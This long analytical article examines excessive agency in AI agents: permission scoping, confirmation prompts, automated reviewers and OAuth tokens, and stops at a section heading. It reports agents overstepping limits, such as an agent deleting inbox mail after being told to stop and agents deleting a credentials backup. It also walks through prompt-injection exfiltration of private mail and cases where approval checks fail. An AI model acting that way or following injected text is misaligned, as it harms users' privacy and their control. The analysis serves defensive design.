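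OWASP's standard for autonomy is looser because it sets no threshold for the "high-impact actions" that need approval, giving only examples such as deleting documents and posting on social media. After an agent has done serious damage, it is easy to say that someone should have approved the action first. The category is therefore useful to a team reviewing its own design, which can decide in advance which actions count as high-impact, but less useful for settling a dispute with a vendor that defined the term differently.

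### A risk category and a product defect

OWASP calls excessive agency a vulnerability, but its entry describes a type of problem and names no product that has it. "Mail assistants have excessive agency" is also a claim about a category. A defect report would need a specific claim that others can check and that describes behaviour the vendor can change, such as that a particular version of an assistant requests permission to send mail even when the customer has switched on only summaries, and offers no narrower setting.

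A similar distinction now has legal consequences in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that the law governs products rather than how an organisation deploys an agent. A mail assistant that always demands full access might count as a product flaw, while an integrator's needlessly broad token is a deployment issue.

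The usual remedies fall on both sides of that division. In Constantin's summary, Wilson recommends read-only tools instead of general connectors, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. An integrator can follow much of this advice, but can't connect a read-only tool to a product that accepts only a general one. Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin recommends reading his argument with both roles in mind.

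### The cost of cutting agency

The central advice of the 2026 list is to assume that the model will be fooled and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when it is. Wilson told ReversingLabs that three years ago prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that careful programming can largely prevent. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. Dave Hayes, a vice president at FusionAuth, which sells identity software, argues that permissions are therefore the better place to spend money. A system can apply fixed rules to what a model is allowed to do, even though the model's behaviour is probabilistic.

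Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency deserves its high rank. He argues that a system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency would make the system less capable and less secure. He also expects security teams to respond to OWASP's advice by adding more gates and approval steps. He says nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces it afresh each time it runs. He would rather see systems that detect failures quickly, identify the cause and adapt to prevent the same failure from recurring.

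The objection is reasonable for an agent whose job is to change things. An agent that repairs software needs write access, because with read access alone it could only describe the problem. The objection is much weaker for the mail agent, which can summarise mail without being able to send it. A read-only token also works without anyone having to predict the model's behaviour. Fast detection would come too late for private mail that had already reached an attacker.

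Still, narrow permissions are inconvenient even for users of the mail agent. A user who starts with summaries and later wants the agent to send a reply has to stop and grant more access. A vendor that expects this has a commercial reason to request full access at the start, and can describe the product as a general assistant that sends mail as an ordinary part of its job. Under that description, the permission is no longer excessive, although the user may never have asked the assistant to send anything.

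## How can anyone show that a permission exceeds the task?

Because a mail assistant's need to send depends on its job, any claim that a permission is excessive has to start by stating the task. The rest is subtraction. If G is the set of permissions an agent holds, and N(t) is the set it needs for a task t, the excess is

E(t) = G − N(t),

meaning everything in G that is not in N(t). Whoever connected the agent can usually look up G, because the service ties each token to a list of permissions. Most of the difficulty lies in establishing N(t).

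### The mail agent, worked through

Suppose the mail agent holds permission to read, send and delete.

| Task | Needed | Excess | Would removing the excess stop the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise mail | Read | Send, delete | Yes |
| Summarise and answer mail | Read, send | Delete | No |
| Summarise and answer mail, treating each recipient as a separate permission | Read, send to people who have written to the user | Delete, send to anyone else | Only if the stolen mail goes to someone who has not written to the user |

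Removing permission to delete would not stop the answering agent from forwarding the inbox. The last two rows describe the same agent doing the same job, but the last row describes its permissions more finely. The agent needs to send mail, but it doesn't need to send it to arbitrary addresses. Even the finer description leaves a gap, because an agent that answers mail must be able to reply to people who write to the user. The attacker is one of them, and can ask the agent to include the stolen messages in its reply. Ruling that out would require a description that also covers content, such as permission to send only replies that quote nothing from other conversations.

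Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by features such as its operation, target, the values it passes and the session it belongs to. A reporter could define permissions by any of these. With enough detail, N(t) shrinks to the exact messages the user would have approved. Every wrong action then exceeds the task by definition, so calling a permission excessive means only that the agent did something unwanted.

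The claim that a permission exceeds the task is useful only if somebody could grant less, so the service's own list of permissions is a good place to start. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) explains that Microsoft's User.Read lets an application read the signed-in user's profile, while User.Read.All lets it read the profile of everyone in the organisation. If an agent holds User.Read.All only to greet its user by name, its developer can remove the excess by requesting User.Read instead. If a mail service offers only one permission to send, the developer has nothing narrower to request. Any fault then lies in the service's list or in the lack of a check in the agent's software.

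### More than one smallest grant

Permissions overlap, so even an exact statement of the task may not identify a single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, defines the authority of a set of permissions F as

A(F) = ⋃ M(s) for all s in F,

where M(s) is the set of operations that permission s authorises. F is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F). It is minimal if no other sufficient grant authorises only a part of what F authorises.

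Xu applied these definitions to the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, had two or more minimal grants, none of which contained another, compared with 3.2% of tasks for Google. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages describe the permission lists and don't measure how often a working agent meets the problem.

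One such task is reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The bigquery permission covers 286 methods, of which 144 change something. The alternative, cloud-platform.read-only, covers 565 methods, of which 61 change something. A reporter could correctly object that an agent with the bigquery permission has too much power to make changes, and its developer could correctly reply that the alternative covers almost twice as many methods.

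A report can show that a permission is excessive without identifying the smallest possible grant. It only has to identify one that is sufficient for the task and authorises strictly less than the agent holds. Permission to read is enough for the summarising agent, and it is less than permission to read, send and delete. The reporter has to argue about which risks matter more only when the agent's grant is already minimal. Xu also cites a 2003 argument by Schneider that nobody can compute the minimum in general. That limits software designed to find the minimum, but a reporter who has already found a smaller sufficient grant doesn't need to find the minimum.

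### When the tasks come later

A general assistant receives its permissions before anyone knows its tasks. For example, a user connects a mailbox and decides later whether to ask the assistant to summarize emails, write a reply or clear out old newsletters.

One possible baseline is the union of N(t) over all the tasks the product advertises. Under this baseline, an assistant that advertises reading, sending and deleting has no excess. If the baseline is the current request, the same assistant has an excess whenever the user asks only for a summary. Noyan takes this stricter view of company agents in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, arguing that they are persistently over-privileged because their fixed credentials cover every tool the role might need for any task.

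The baseline affects what the vendor would have to change. If no advertised function uses a permission, the vendor can stop requesting it without breaking anything. If some functions use it but the user's current request does not, the permission is excessive because the product was granted everything at the start. To fix this, the vendor would have to redesign the product to request permissions as tasks arise, and it can more easily classify that change as a new feature than as a bug fix.

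Permissions can also outlast the need for them. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of authority that agents still hold after use, distinguishes between authorizing each call and maintaining least privilege over an agent's lifetime. If an assistant needed to send one reply on Monday and can still send on Friday, it has kept a permission it no longer needs, even if every call it made that week was authorized. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), describes servers that request more permissions as they gain features but keep them after developers retire those features.

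A single request can leave the boundary vague too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so an agent has to infer its scope from context. In its example, a user asks an agent to tidy up a directory of five files, only two of which are rubbish. Three of the four agents tested also deleted a backup file containing credentials. The task required permission to delete some files but not the backup, and the user had never told the agents that the backup was off-limits.

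### Declarations and code

The developer's own description of a product is the easiest baseline to defend, because the vendor can't say that the reporter invented it, but it is often missing. Longo and colleagues collected more than 8,000 third-party applications for Microsoft 365, and only 1,069 disclosed both a description and a list of permissions. These applications were not specifically agents, but an agent that connects to Microsoft 365 uses the same permission system.

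Longo and colleagues sorted the applications into 24 topics by their descriptions and looked for any whose permissions were unusual for their topic, using what similar products request as a rough measure of need. They found applications with access to an organisation's entire directory and no clear reason for it, but an application that requests too much will look normal if its competitors do the same. Microsoft's permission table is a more independent baseline. According to Xu, it marks the permissions that Microsoft recommends as least privileged for an operation, so a reporter could compare an agent's permissions with a recommendation that neither the reporter nor the agent's developer wrote.

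Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can show which permissions the code requires. *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011) compared the permissions that Android apps requested with those that the calls in their code required. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Their code required 1,896 permissions, but their developers had granted 538,390, counting each one covered by a wildcard. Only 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed, and wildcards made the excess much worse because each one grants a whole group of permissions at once.

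Static analysis transfers only partly to agents. It can find permissions that no function uses, but it can't identify unnecessary functions, which OWASP treats as a separate root cause. For example, if the mail tool's code contains a send function, the analysis will count permission to send as needed, even if the user only ever asks for summaries.

Many MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through that protocol, have no list of granted permissions to compare with what a task needs. Android requires permission checks and isolates apps from one another, whereas MCP servers typically run directly on the user's machine with few such limits. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed the code of 2,562 servers and found 1,438 that used network functions and 1,237 that used system functions, such as starting other programs. The study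 did not define what each server's task required, so these counts don't show how many servers have more power than they need. A server that fetches web pages, for example, has to use the network.

### Past use and the choice of tools

Usage logs show which permissions an agent has used, so a developer can consider removing the others. But a three-month log may miss a permission that the agent needs once a year. Daily use doesn't prove that a permission is necessary either, because the agent may habitually pick a broader tool than the task requires.

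In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested for this habit in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and the researchers checked that any one of them could complete the task. An agent failed if it used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones. Of eleven models, six failed in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 failed in fewer than 10%.

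Simulated connection errors, which had nothing to do with permissions, made agents more likely to switch to higher-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only five scenarios. In 13 scenarios it switched to one after trying a single lower-privilege tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, used a different definition of need and found much higher failure rates. They placed tools, and the written "skills" that tell an agent how to do a kind of task, on a five-level scale from observation to administrative control. They defined need as the lowest level that would do the job. Across ten models, failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 52.7% on 600 requests to choose a skill, and from 45.2% to 66.6% on 1,543 requests to choose tools. The failures include empty or unusable answers, which account for 14.6 percentage points of GPT-5.5's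 62.5% failure rate on tools.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the best models in Yang and colleagues' test, but it failed on 40.3% of the skill requests and 56.8% of the tool requests in *FORTIS*. Differences between the tests could explain much of this gap. In *FORTIS*, the narrow option often requires more steps or details than the broad one, and choosing even one tool outside the smallest sufficient set counts as over-privilege. People also found this definition hard to apply in a few cases. Reviewers disagreed with seven of 200 sampled labels, mainly over whether the true minimum was one broad tool or several narrow ones.

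Instructions probably also affect how much authority models choose. Xu gave six models lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones and told them to choose the grant with the least additional authority. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. *FORTIS* gave no such instruction when it asked models to choose a skill. These experiments do not measure how much permission deployed agents hold, but they show that a log of what an agent used is weak evidence of what it needed.

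A more direct test is to remove a permission and see whether the agent can still do the task. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, which adds restrictions to an existing benchmark for coding agents and measures the change in success and cost. The operating system enforces limits on network access, files and privileges. One setting removes only root privilege, the right to act as the machine's administrator. If agents succeed just as often without it, those tasks did not need it. A drop in success is harder to interpret. The agents do not know about the restrictions in advance, so they may fail because they did not look for another way to do the task.

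### MiniScope

The remaining method works out which permissions the agent needs for each request. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) describe *MiniScope*, a program that sits between an agent and the user's accounts. The agent starts with no permissions. For each request, it submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers them. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new permissions and blocks calls that the approved permissions don't cover.

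MiniScope takes from each service's documentation the OAuth scopes, or named permissions, that authorise each call. It treats one scope as narrower than another if the calls it authorises are a subset of the other's. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the best result, because several unrelated scopes may authorise the same call, as happens with 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. MiniScope therefore sets xᵥ to 1 if it selects scope v and to 0 if it doesn't, and minimises

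Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

subject to the condition that the selected scopes cover every planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises. Developers can substitute a different measure of cost, and doing so could change which grant counts as smallest.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. A language model wrote the roughly 2,600 requests, because little data on real requests was public. For comparison, the researchers asked five language models to choose the scopes. Judged against MiniScope's own solution, the proprietary models, all from 2025, found the optimal set 70% to 83% of the time, and the open-source models did so 20% to 34% of the time. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to approve 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

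The researchers also applied the calculation to ChatGPT and Claude connectors, which link those assistants to other services. Here the need was the smallest grant that covered the functions the connector offered. Six of the nine connectors they list requested more:

| Connector | Methods covered by the requested permissions | Methods covered by the smallest sufficient grant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
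| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested permission to change and delete emails and events, although the interface advertised only the ability to read them. Claude's connectors for the same services requested no permissions beyond the functions advertised. The sample is small and the vendors may have changed their connectors since 2025, but the comparison is strong because it measures permissions against each vendor's own list of functions.

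It still wouldn't settle the case of the answering agent. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope gives no guarantee against an attack that stays within the permissions granted, such as one that changes the values in an approved type of call. They suggest limiting a Slack message to the channel or person named in the plan, but leave this as an optional extension because users might approve a stream of detailed requests without reading them.

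### If the model states its own needs

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions the agent's plan requires, but the model that writes the plan may have read an attacker's text. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks the agent to answer an email. The email tells the agent to delete it after replying and to add this step to the plan, and the agent adds it. MiniScope then correctly calculates that the plan requires permission to send and delete, but the plan needs the delete permission only because of the attacker's instruction. In the example, the extra permission is not granted and the task stops, but that protection depends on the user noticing the change.

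Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that letting a model set its own limits is circular, because the injection that corrupts a tool call could corrupt the limits too. *Delegation Without Trust*, from the security company VotalAI, makes the same point: "If the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." Mellafe Zuvic's solution excludes model output from the policy entirely, even when an operator writes the policy in advance. That removes the circularity, but an operator can't easily write rules for a general assistant whose tasks are still unknown.

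*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) offers a compromise for coding agents. Its system, CapScope, predicts a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent can read repository text or tool output. Hostile text that arrives later can't influence the prediction, though text that the user unknowingly pasted into the request still could. Zhu and colleagues raise this possibility about user prompts in general. The prediction can also be wrong without any attack, and a ceiling that is too high gives the agent excess permissions from the start.

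A reporter should be equally careful about using a model to establish N(t). The vulnerable agent's answer that it needed permission to send may come from the attacker's email. If the reporter relies on another model's judgment that the agent didn't need that permission, the vendor can fairly ask how anyone checked the judgment.

### What a report would have to contain

To prove that a permission exceeds the task, a report would need to include:

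1. **The task and its source.** A product page that promises only summaries, or a setting labelled "read-only", is better evidence than the reporter's opinion of what the product should do. For a general assistant, the report also has to say whether the baseline is the product's advertised functions or one user's request.
2. **The permissions the agent held.** These should come from the token or the approval screen, with the product version, the settings and the date.
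3. **A smaller grant that the service actually offers.** It does not have to be the smallest possible.
4. **A test with the smaller grant.** The task should still work. If the claim is about the whole product, every advertised function should work, including those that people seldom use.
5. **The attack under both grants.** The excess exists whether or not anyone exploits it, but this comparison shows that it matters. The reporter should repeat each attempt, because results vary between runs.
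6. **The party that can reduce the grant.** This is the vendor if the product accepts only full access, and otherwise usually the integrator.

The published comparison for ChatGPT's Gmail connector covers most of the first three items. A full report would also include a test of the connector with the smaller grant and an attack that used one of the 18 methods that this grant does not allow.

For the summarising agent, a reporter can supply every item by replacing the token with a read-only one. For the answering agent, the reporter can't supply the third item if the mail service has no send permission that limits recipients, because there is no narrower permission to test. The stronger complaint in that case is that nothing checked where the message was going.

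## Do confirmation prompts fix the flaw?

The simplest way to check where the answering agent sends mail is for its software to show the user each message and wait for approval before sending it. Vendors already rely heavily on such confirmation prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 production systems they examined included approval of individual actions.

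### What a prompt changes

A confirmation prompt stops the agent from using a permission without approval, so in OWASP's terms it addresses excessive autonomy. The agent still has the permission, and the excess, E(t), is unchanged.

A confirmation prompt doesn't remove the token's permission to send mail. If a software update accidentally disables the prompt, or the user turns it off, the agent can send mail unsupervised again. Anyone who steals the token can also send mail without seeing a prompt. A read-only token would prevent all three problems because it can't be used to send mail.

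For the summarising agent, a prompt is therefore a weaker fix than removing the ability to send, because the user has to keep refusing an action the agent never needed. The answering agent does need to send, so a prompt may be the best fix available.

### What a sound prompt needs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction, like Lemkin's to Replit's agent, was only text for the model, and no software blocked the deletions until she approved them. In a sound confirmation prompt, software outside the model asks the person and holds the tool call until they respond.

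OWASP says that either the tool or the system receiving the request can require the user's approval. In its example of a tool that posts to social media, the approval step is part of the function that posts. A mail tool built the same way could not send a message without first prompting the user.

The prompt also has to show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, counts 31 in which approval prompts were uninformative because they showed commands rather than the effects on the user's files. A short command that runs a setup script looks routine, whatever the script contains. The mail agent's prompt would be similarly uninformative if it said only "Allow the assistant to send mail?" The user needs to see every recipient's full address, the whole text and any attachments.

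An approval should cover only the action shown. In Biometric Update, *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a design for an assistant that files access requests. The user's confirmation names the agent, the account, the resource and one permitted action. It expires if unused, and the receiving system accepts it only once. A different resource or level of access needs a new confirmation. Under the same rules, approval of a reply to one person would not cover a reply to someone else or an edited version of the same reply.

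Circumstances can also change between approval and action. Suppose the user approves a message to a project mailing list, and someone adds an outside address to the list before the agent sends it. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes checking again at the moment of commitment, when the action takes effect, and measures such a check by two rates:

ICR = Pr[commit | the action is no longer valid]

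VR = Pr[commit | the action is still valid]

A good check has a low invalid-commit rate (ICR) and a high valid-retention rate (VR). A check that refused everything would score zero on both.

Finally, only the person should be able to answer a confirmation prompt. Vuppala notes that if an agent can press its own approve button, the record of approval means nothing. For riskier requests, he recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a biometric check. Researchers have shown that approvals can be misrepresented or obtained without the person's intent.

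With a sound prompt, the user of the summarising agent would see a request to send private messages to an unfamiliar address when they had asked only for a summary. That should be easy to refuse. The user of the answering agent might see a normal reply to someone who had written to them, with a few lines from another conversation near the end. To catch the theft, they would have to read the whole reply and notice that those lines didn't belong.

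### How people answer

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

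Anthropic commissioned a study of whether people notice a dangerous command in a confirmation prompt. The 1,053 participants, all paid professional testers, did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

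The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. People who approve without reading get through more prompts, so the decline may partly reflect a larger share of such people among those who reached 50. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with automated review, so an independent replication would be valuable.

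People did much better in Yan's experiment, which involved 113 participants from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent that proposed 18 actions over a fictional day. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were not, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones. Thirty of them allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, so approving an unnecessary action wasn't necessarily a mistake.

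Two differences between the studies probably explain part of the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Yan's participants also had reason to refuse more than a third of the requests, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command per session. A mail prompt can be as readable as Yan's, but malicious requests would probably be as rare as in Anthropic's test.

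Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, where answers could overlap, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. However, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

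One interviewee stopped caring about the prompts because so many of them were for similar permissions. Salerno and colleagues review older research on browser warnings and security dialogues, which found that repeated exposure can reduce attention and that presentation affects how people respond. An answering agent would be especially prone to this problem because most of its prompts would look alike.

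### How many bad requests get through

If the user sees B bad requests and refuses each with probability d, the expected number that get through is B(1 − d). If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − dᴮ.

For example, an agent might ask for approval 200 times a day, with four bad requests among them. A redesigned version might ask only about the 20 most consequential actions, including the same four.

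| Prompts | Refusal rate for bad requests | Expected number approved, out of four | Chance that at least one is approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5%, Anthropic's rate after 50 or more prompts | 3.8 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 17%, Anthropic's rate early in a session | 3.3 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 59.6%, Yan's rate when people approved every action | 1.6 | 87% |

The table shows that cutting the number of prompts achieves little unless people also become much better at judging the ones that remain. To keep the chance of approving at least one bad request below 10%, the user would have to refuse each bad request more than 97% of the time. The rates come from different people doing different work, so the table doesn't predict results for any particular product.

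Confirmation prompts take time even when every request is harmless. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, 200 prompts a day would take 26 minutes, not counting the time needed to return to other work. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

Many people respond by turning the prompts off, so adding too many may defeat their purpose. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had set the agent to run without approval.

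### Asking less often

Vendors can reserve prompts for actions with serious consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. It says products should have an explicit rule for payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and external messages. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a similar policy for its coding agent, Codex. The agent does low-risk work inside a restricted environment without interruption and stops for review before riskier actions.

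A mail agent could likewise read and draft freely but ask before sending or deleting. That would work well if the agent mostly summarised mail and only occasionally sent a message. An agent that answered mail all day would still produce many similar prompts.

Yan also tested rules that users set in advance. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. It is unclear from the experiment why people who had set rules approved more readily, but the result is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will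 make people more careful.

The user can also approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to examine plans more closely. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another way to write the code, so 39% isn't a detection rate for attacks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later call. For example, a user could reasonably approve the plan "Answer today's routine mail", and the agent could still include stolen messages in one of the replies.

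Approval can also come at several points during a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at intermediate steps with confirmation at the end in simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. According to Salerno and colleagues, its 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. The agents in that study made ordinary mistakes and weren't under attack. For the mail agent, any check has to come before sending, because the user can't undo a disclosure afterward.

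### Automated review

A second model can also answer the prompts. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Wang and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 production systems they analysed relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

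OpenAI offers a similar option for Codex and describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent keeps the same permissions, including any it doesn't need.

Automated review greatly reduces interruptions. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions would have required the user's approval under manual review. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

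Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study of paid testers. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had stopped. In an earlier evaluation, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. It usually identified the danger in the actions it missed, but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic says automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

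Its effect on prompt injection is harder to judge because very few of the tested attacks succeeded even without it. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. With no additional safeguards, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models.

Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the content the agent has read, which makes it harder for injected text to influence the reviewer. This information would also be enough to detect that a request to summarise mail doesn't call for sending any. With the answering agent, however, the reviewer would receive the text of a reply without a record of which conversation each part came from, so the limit Gallo proved for checks that ignore lineage applies here too.

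*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that gave them little transparency or control.

### Proposing and committing a change

In a stricter design, the agent can only propose a change, and a separate component commits it using its own credential. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) allows an agent to base a proposal on outdated information, but only an authoritative service can put the proposal into effect, after verifying it and checking that the information it depends on is still current.

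The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to agents that manage computer networks. An agent may draft a configuration change but not apply it. The draft has to pass checks that the agent can't bypass, which may include fixed policies, human approval and a limited trial with a way to reverse the change. According to Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, the survey treats excessive agency as a failure to implement this split cleanly. That is too narrow as a general account, because an agent with unnecessary access to every patient's records is dangerous even if it can't change them.

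OWASP's advice that the user should press "send" on every draft could describe either a confirmation prompt or a split in permissions. The agent might hold a token that can send mail, with software that waits for the user's approval. Or it might only be able to save drafts, which the user sends from an ordinary mail program. The user does almost the same thing in both cases, but the drafts-only agent can't send mail even if a prompt is skipped. If the mail service doesn't offer a drafts-only permission, the vendor can keep the sending token in a separate service that acts only on the user's approval.

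Splitting the two steps is most valuable for irreversible actions. *Cordon* (2026) proposes letting software undo local changes but holding back external effects until they pass validation. A user may be able to recover a deleted message from the bin, but can't take back private mail that has reached an attacker.

The design still needs someone or something to decide what to commit. If the user presses "send" on every draft without reading it, the attacker gets the mail anyway. The design also has less evidence behind it than its popularity among researchers might suggest. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations.

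### When to report the prompt

A missing prompt is easiest to report as a separate defect when the vendor has promised one. If a setting is labeled "ask before sending" and the agent sends without asking, the reporter can demonstrate the fault with a harmless message, without staging an attack or arguing about which permissions the task requires.

Without such a promise, the reporter has to argue that the action is serious enough to need approval. The vendor's other products may provide evidence that approval was feasible. For example, Michael and Roesner found in mid-2026 that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, while its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions for that browser. A reporter could cite the chat mode, although the vendor might reply that browsing involves too many steps for the same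 approach.

A weak prompt can also be a defect in its own right. It may leave out the recipient, apply the approval of one message to a later one, or accept an answer that the user didn't give. A reporter can test for these faults by comparing what the user saw and approved with what the mail service did.

The report should go to whoever controls the confirmation prompt. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), based on 695 documented incidents, concludes that how an organisation deploys an agent helps determine what users can see, stop and undo. If the vendor supplied a sound prompt and the integrator disabled it, the report should go to the integrator.

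A confirmation prompt is a poor fix for a permission the task doesn't need. The vendor could remove the summarising agent's ability to send, but a prompt would make the user responsible for catching every misuse. If the user approved a theft by mistake, the vendor could say the user had consented. A report about this agent should name the excess permission as the flaw and explain that a prompt would leave it in place.

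A confirmation prompt for the answering agent also moves the decision to the user, but here the user has a real decision to make and is often the best judge of whether a message should be sent. The vendor still needs evidence that people can make that decision reliably. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how often people detect a problem, how well they intervene, how much time and effort it takes, and whether they can recover afterwards. If a vendor wants to close the case by adding a prompt, a reporter can reasonably ask for those results.

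## Do scoped tokens and per-call checks fix the flaw?

Software can refuse a bad action without relying on a person to notice it. A mail service can reject any request that the agent's token doesn't cover, and software between the model and the tool can reject a request based on its values, such as an unfamiliar recipient. A narrow token is enough to stop the summarising agent from sending mail. The answering agent also needs a check on values, and even then some thefts would get through.

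### What a token limits

In OAuth, the agent's software is the client, the mail service holds the data, and an authorization server asks the user for consent and issues an access token. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, describes the same arrangement for a desktop assistant that opens files. There, the file store validates the token, checks that it was meant for that store, and enforces the token's limits.

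A token's scope is the set of operations it permits, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standard *RFC 9396* calls its "limited capability". The token's audience is the service it is meant for, and its lifetime is how long it works. A short lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen token, and a fixed audience stops the thief from using it at another service. Neither would have protected the mail agent's user, because the agent used an unexpired token at the right service. Of the three, only scope limits what the agent can do there.

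Suppose the summarising agent has a read-only token. It reads the new messages, including the attacker's, and the model follows the attacker's instruction to search for private mail. The search succeeds because searching counts as reading. The model then tries to email what it found to the attacker's address. The mail service refuses because the token's scope doesn't include sending, so the theft by email fails.

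But the token governs only the mail service. If the agent can also open web pages, the attacker can tell it to open a web address that contains the stolen text, and the mail service will never receive a request it could refuse.

### When a refusal leads to a request for more

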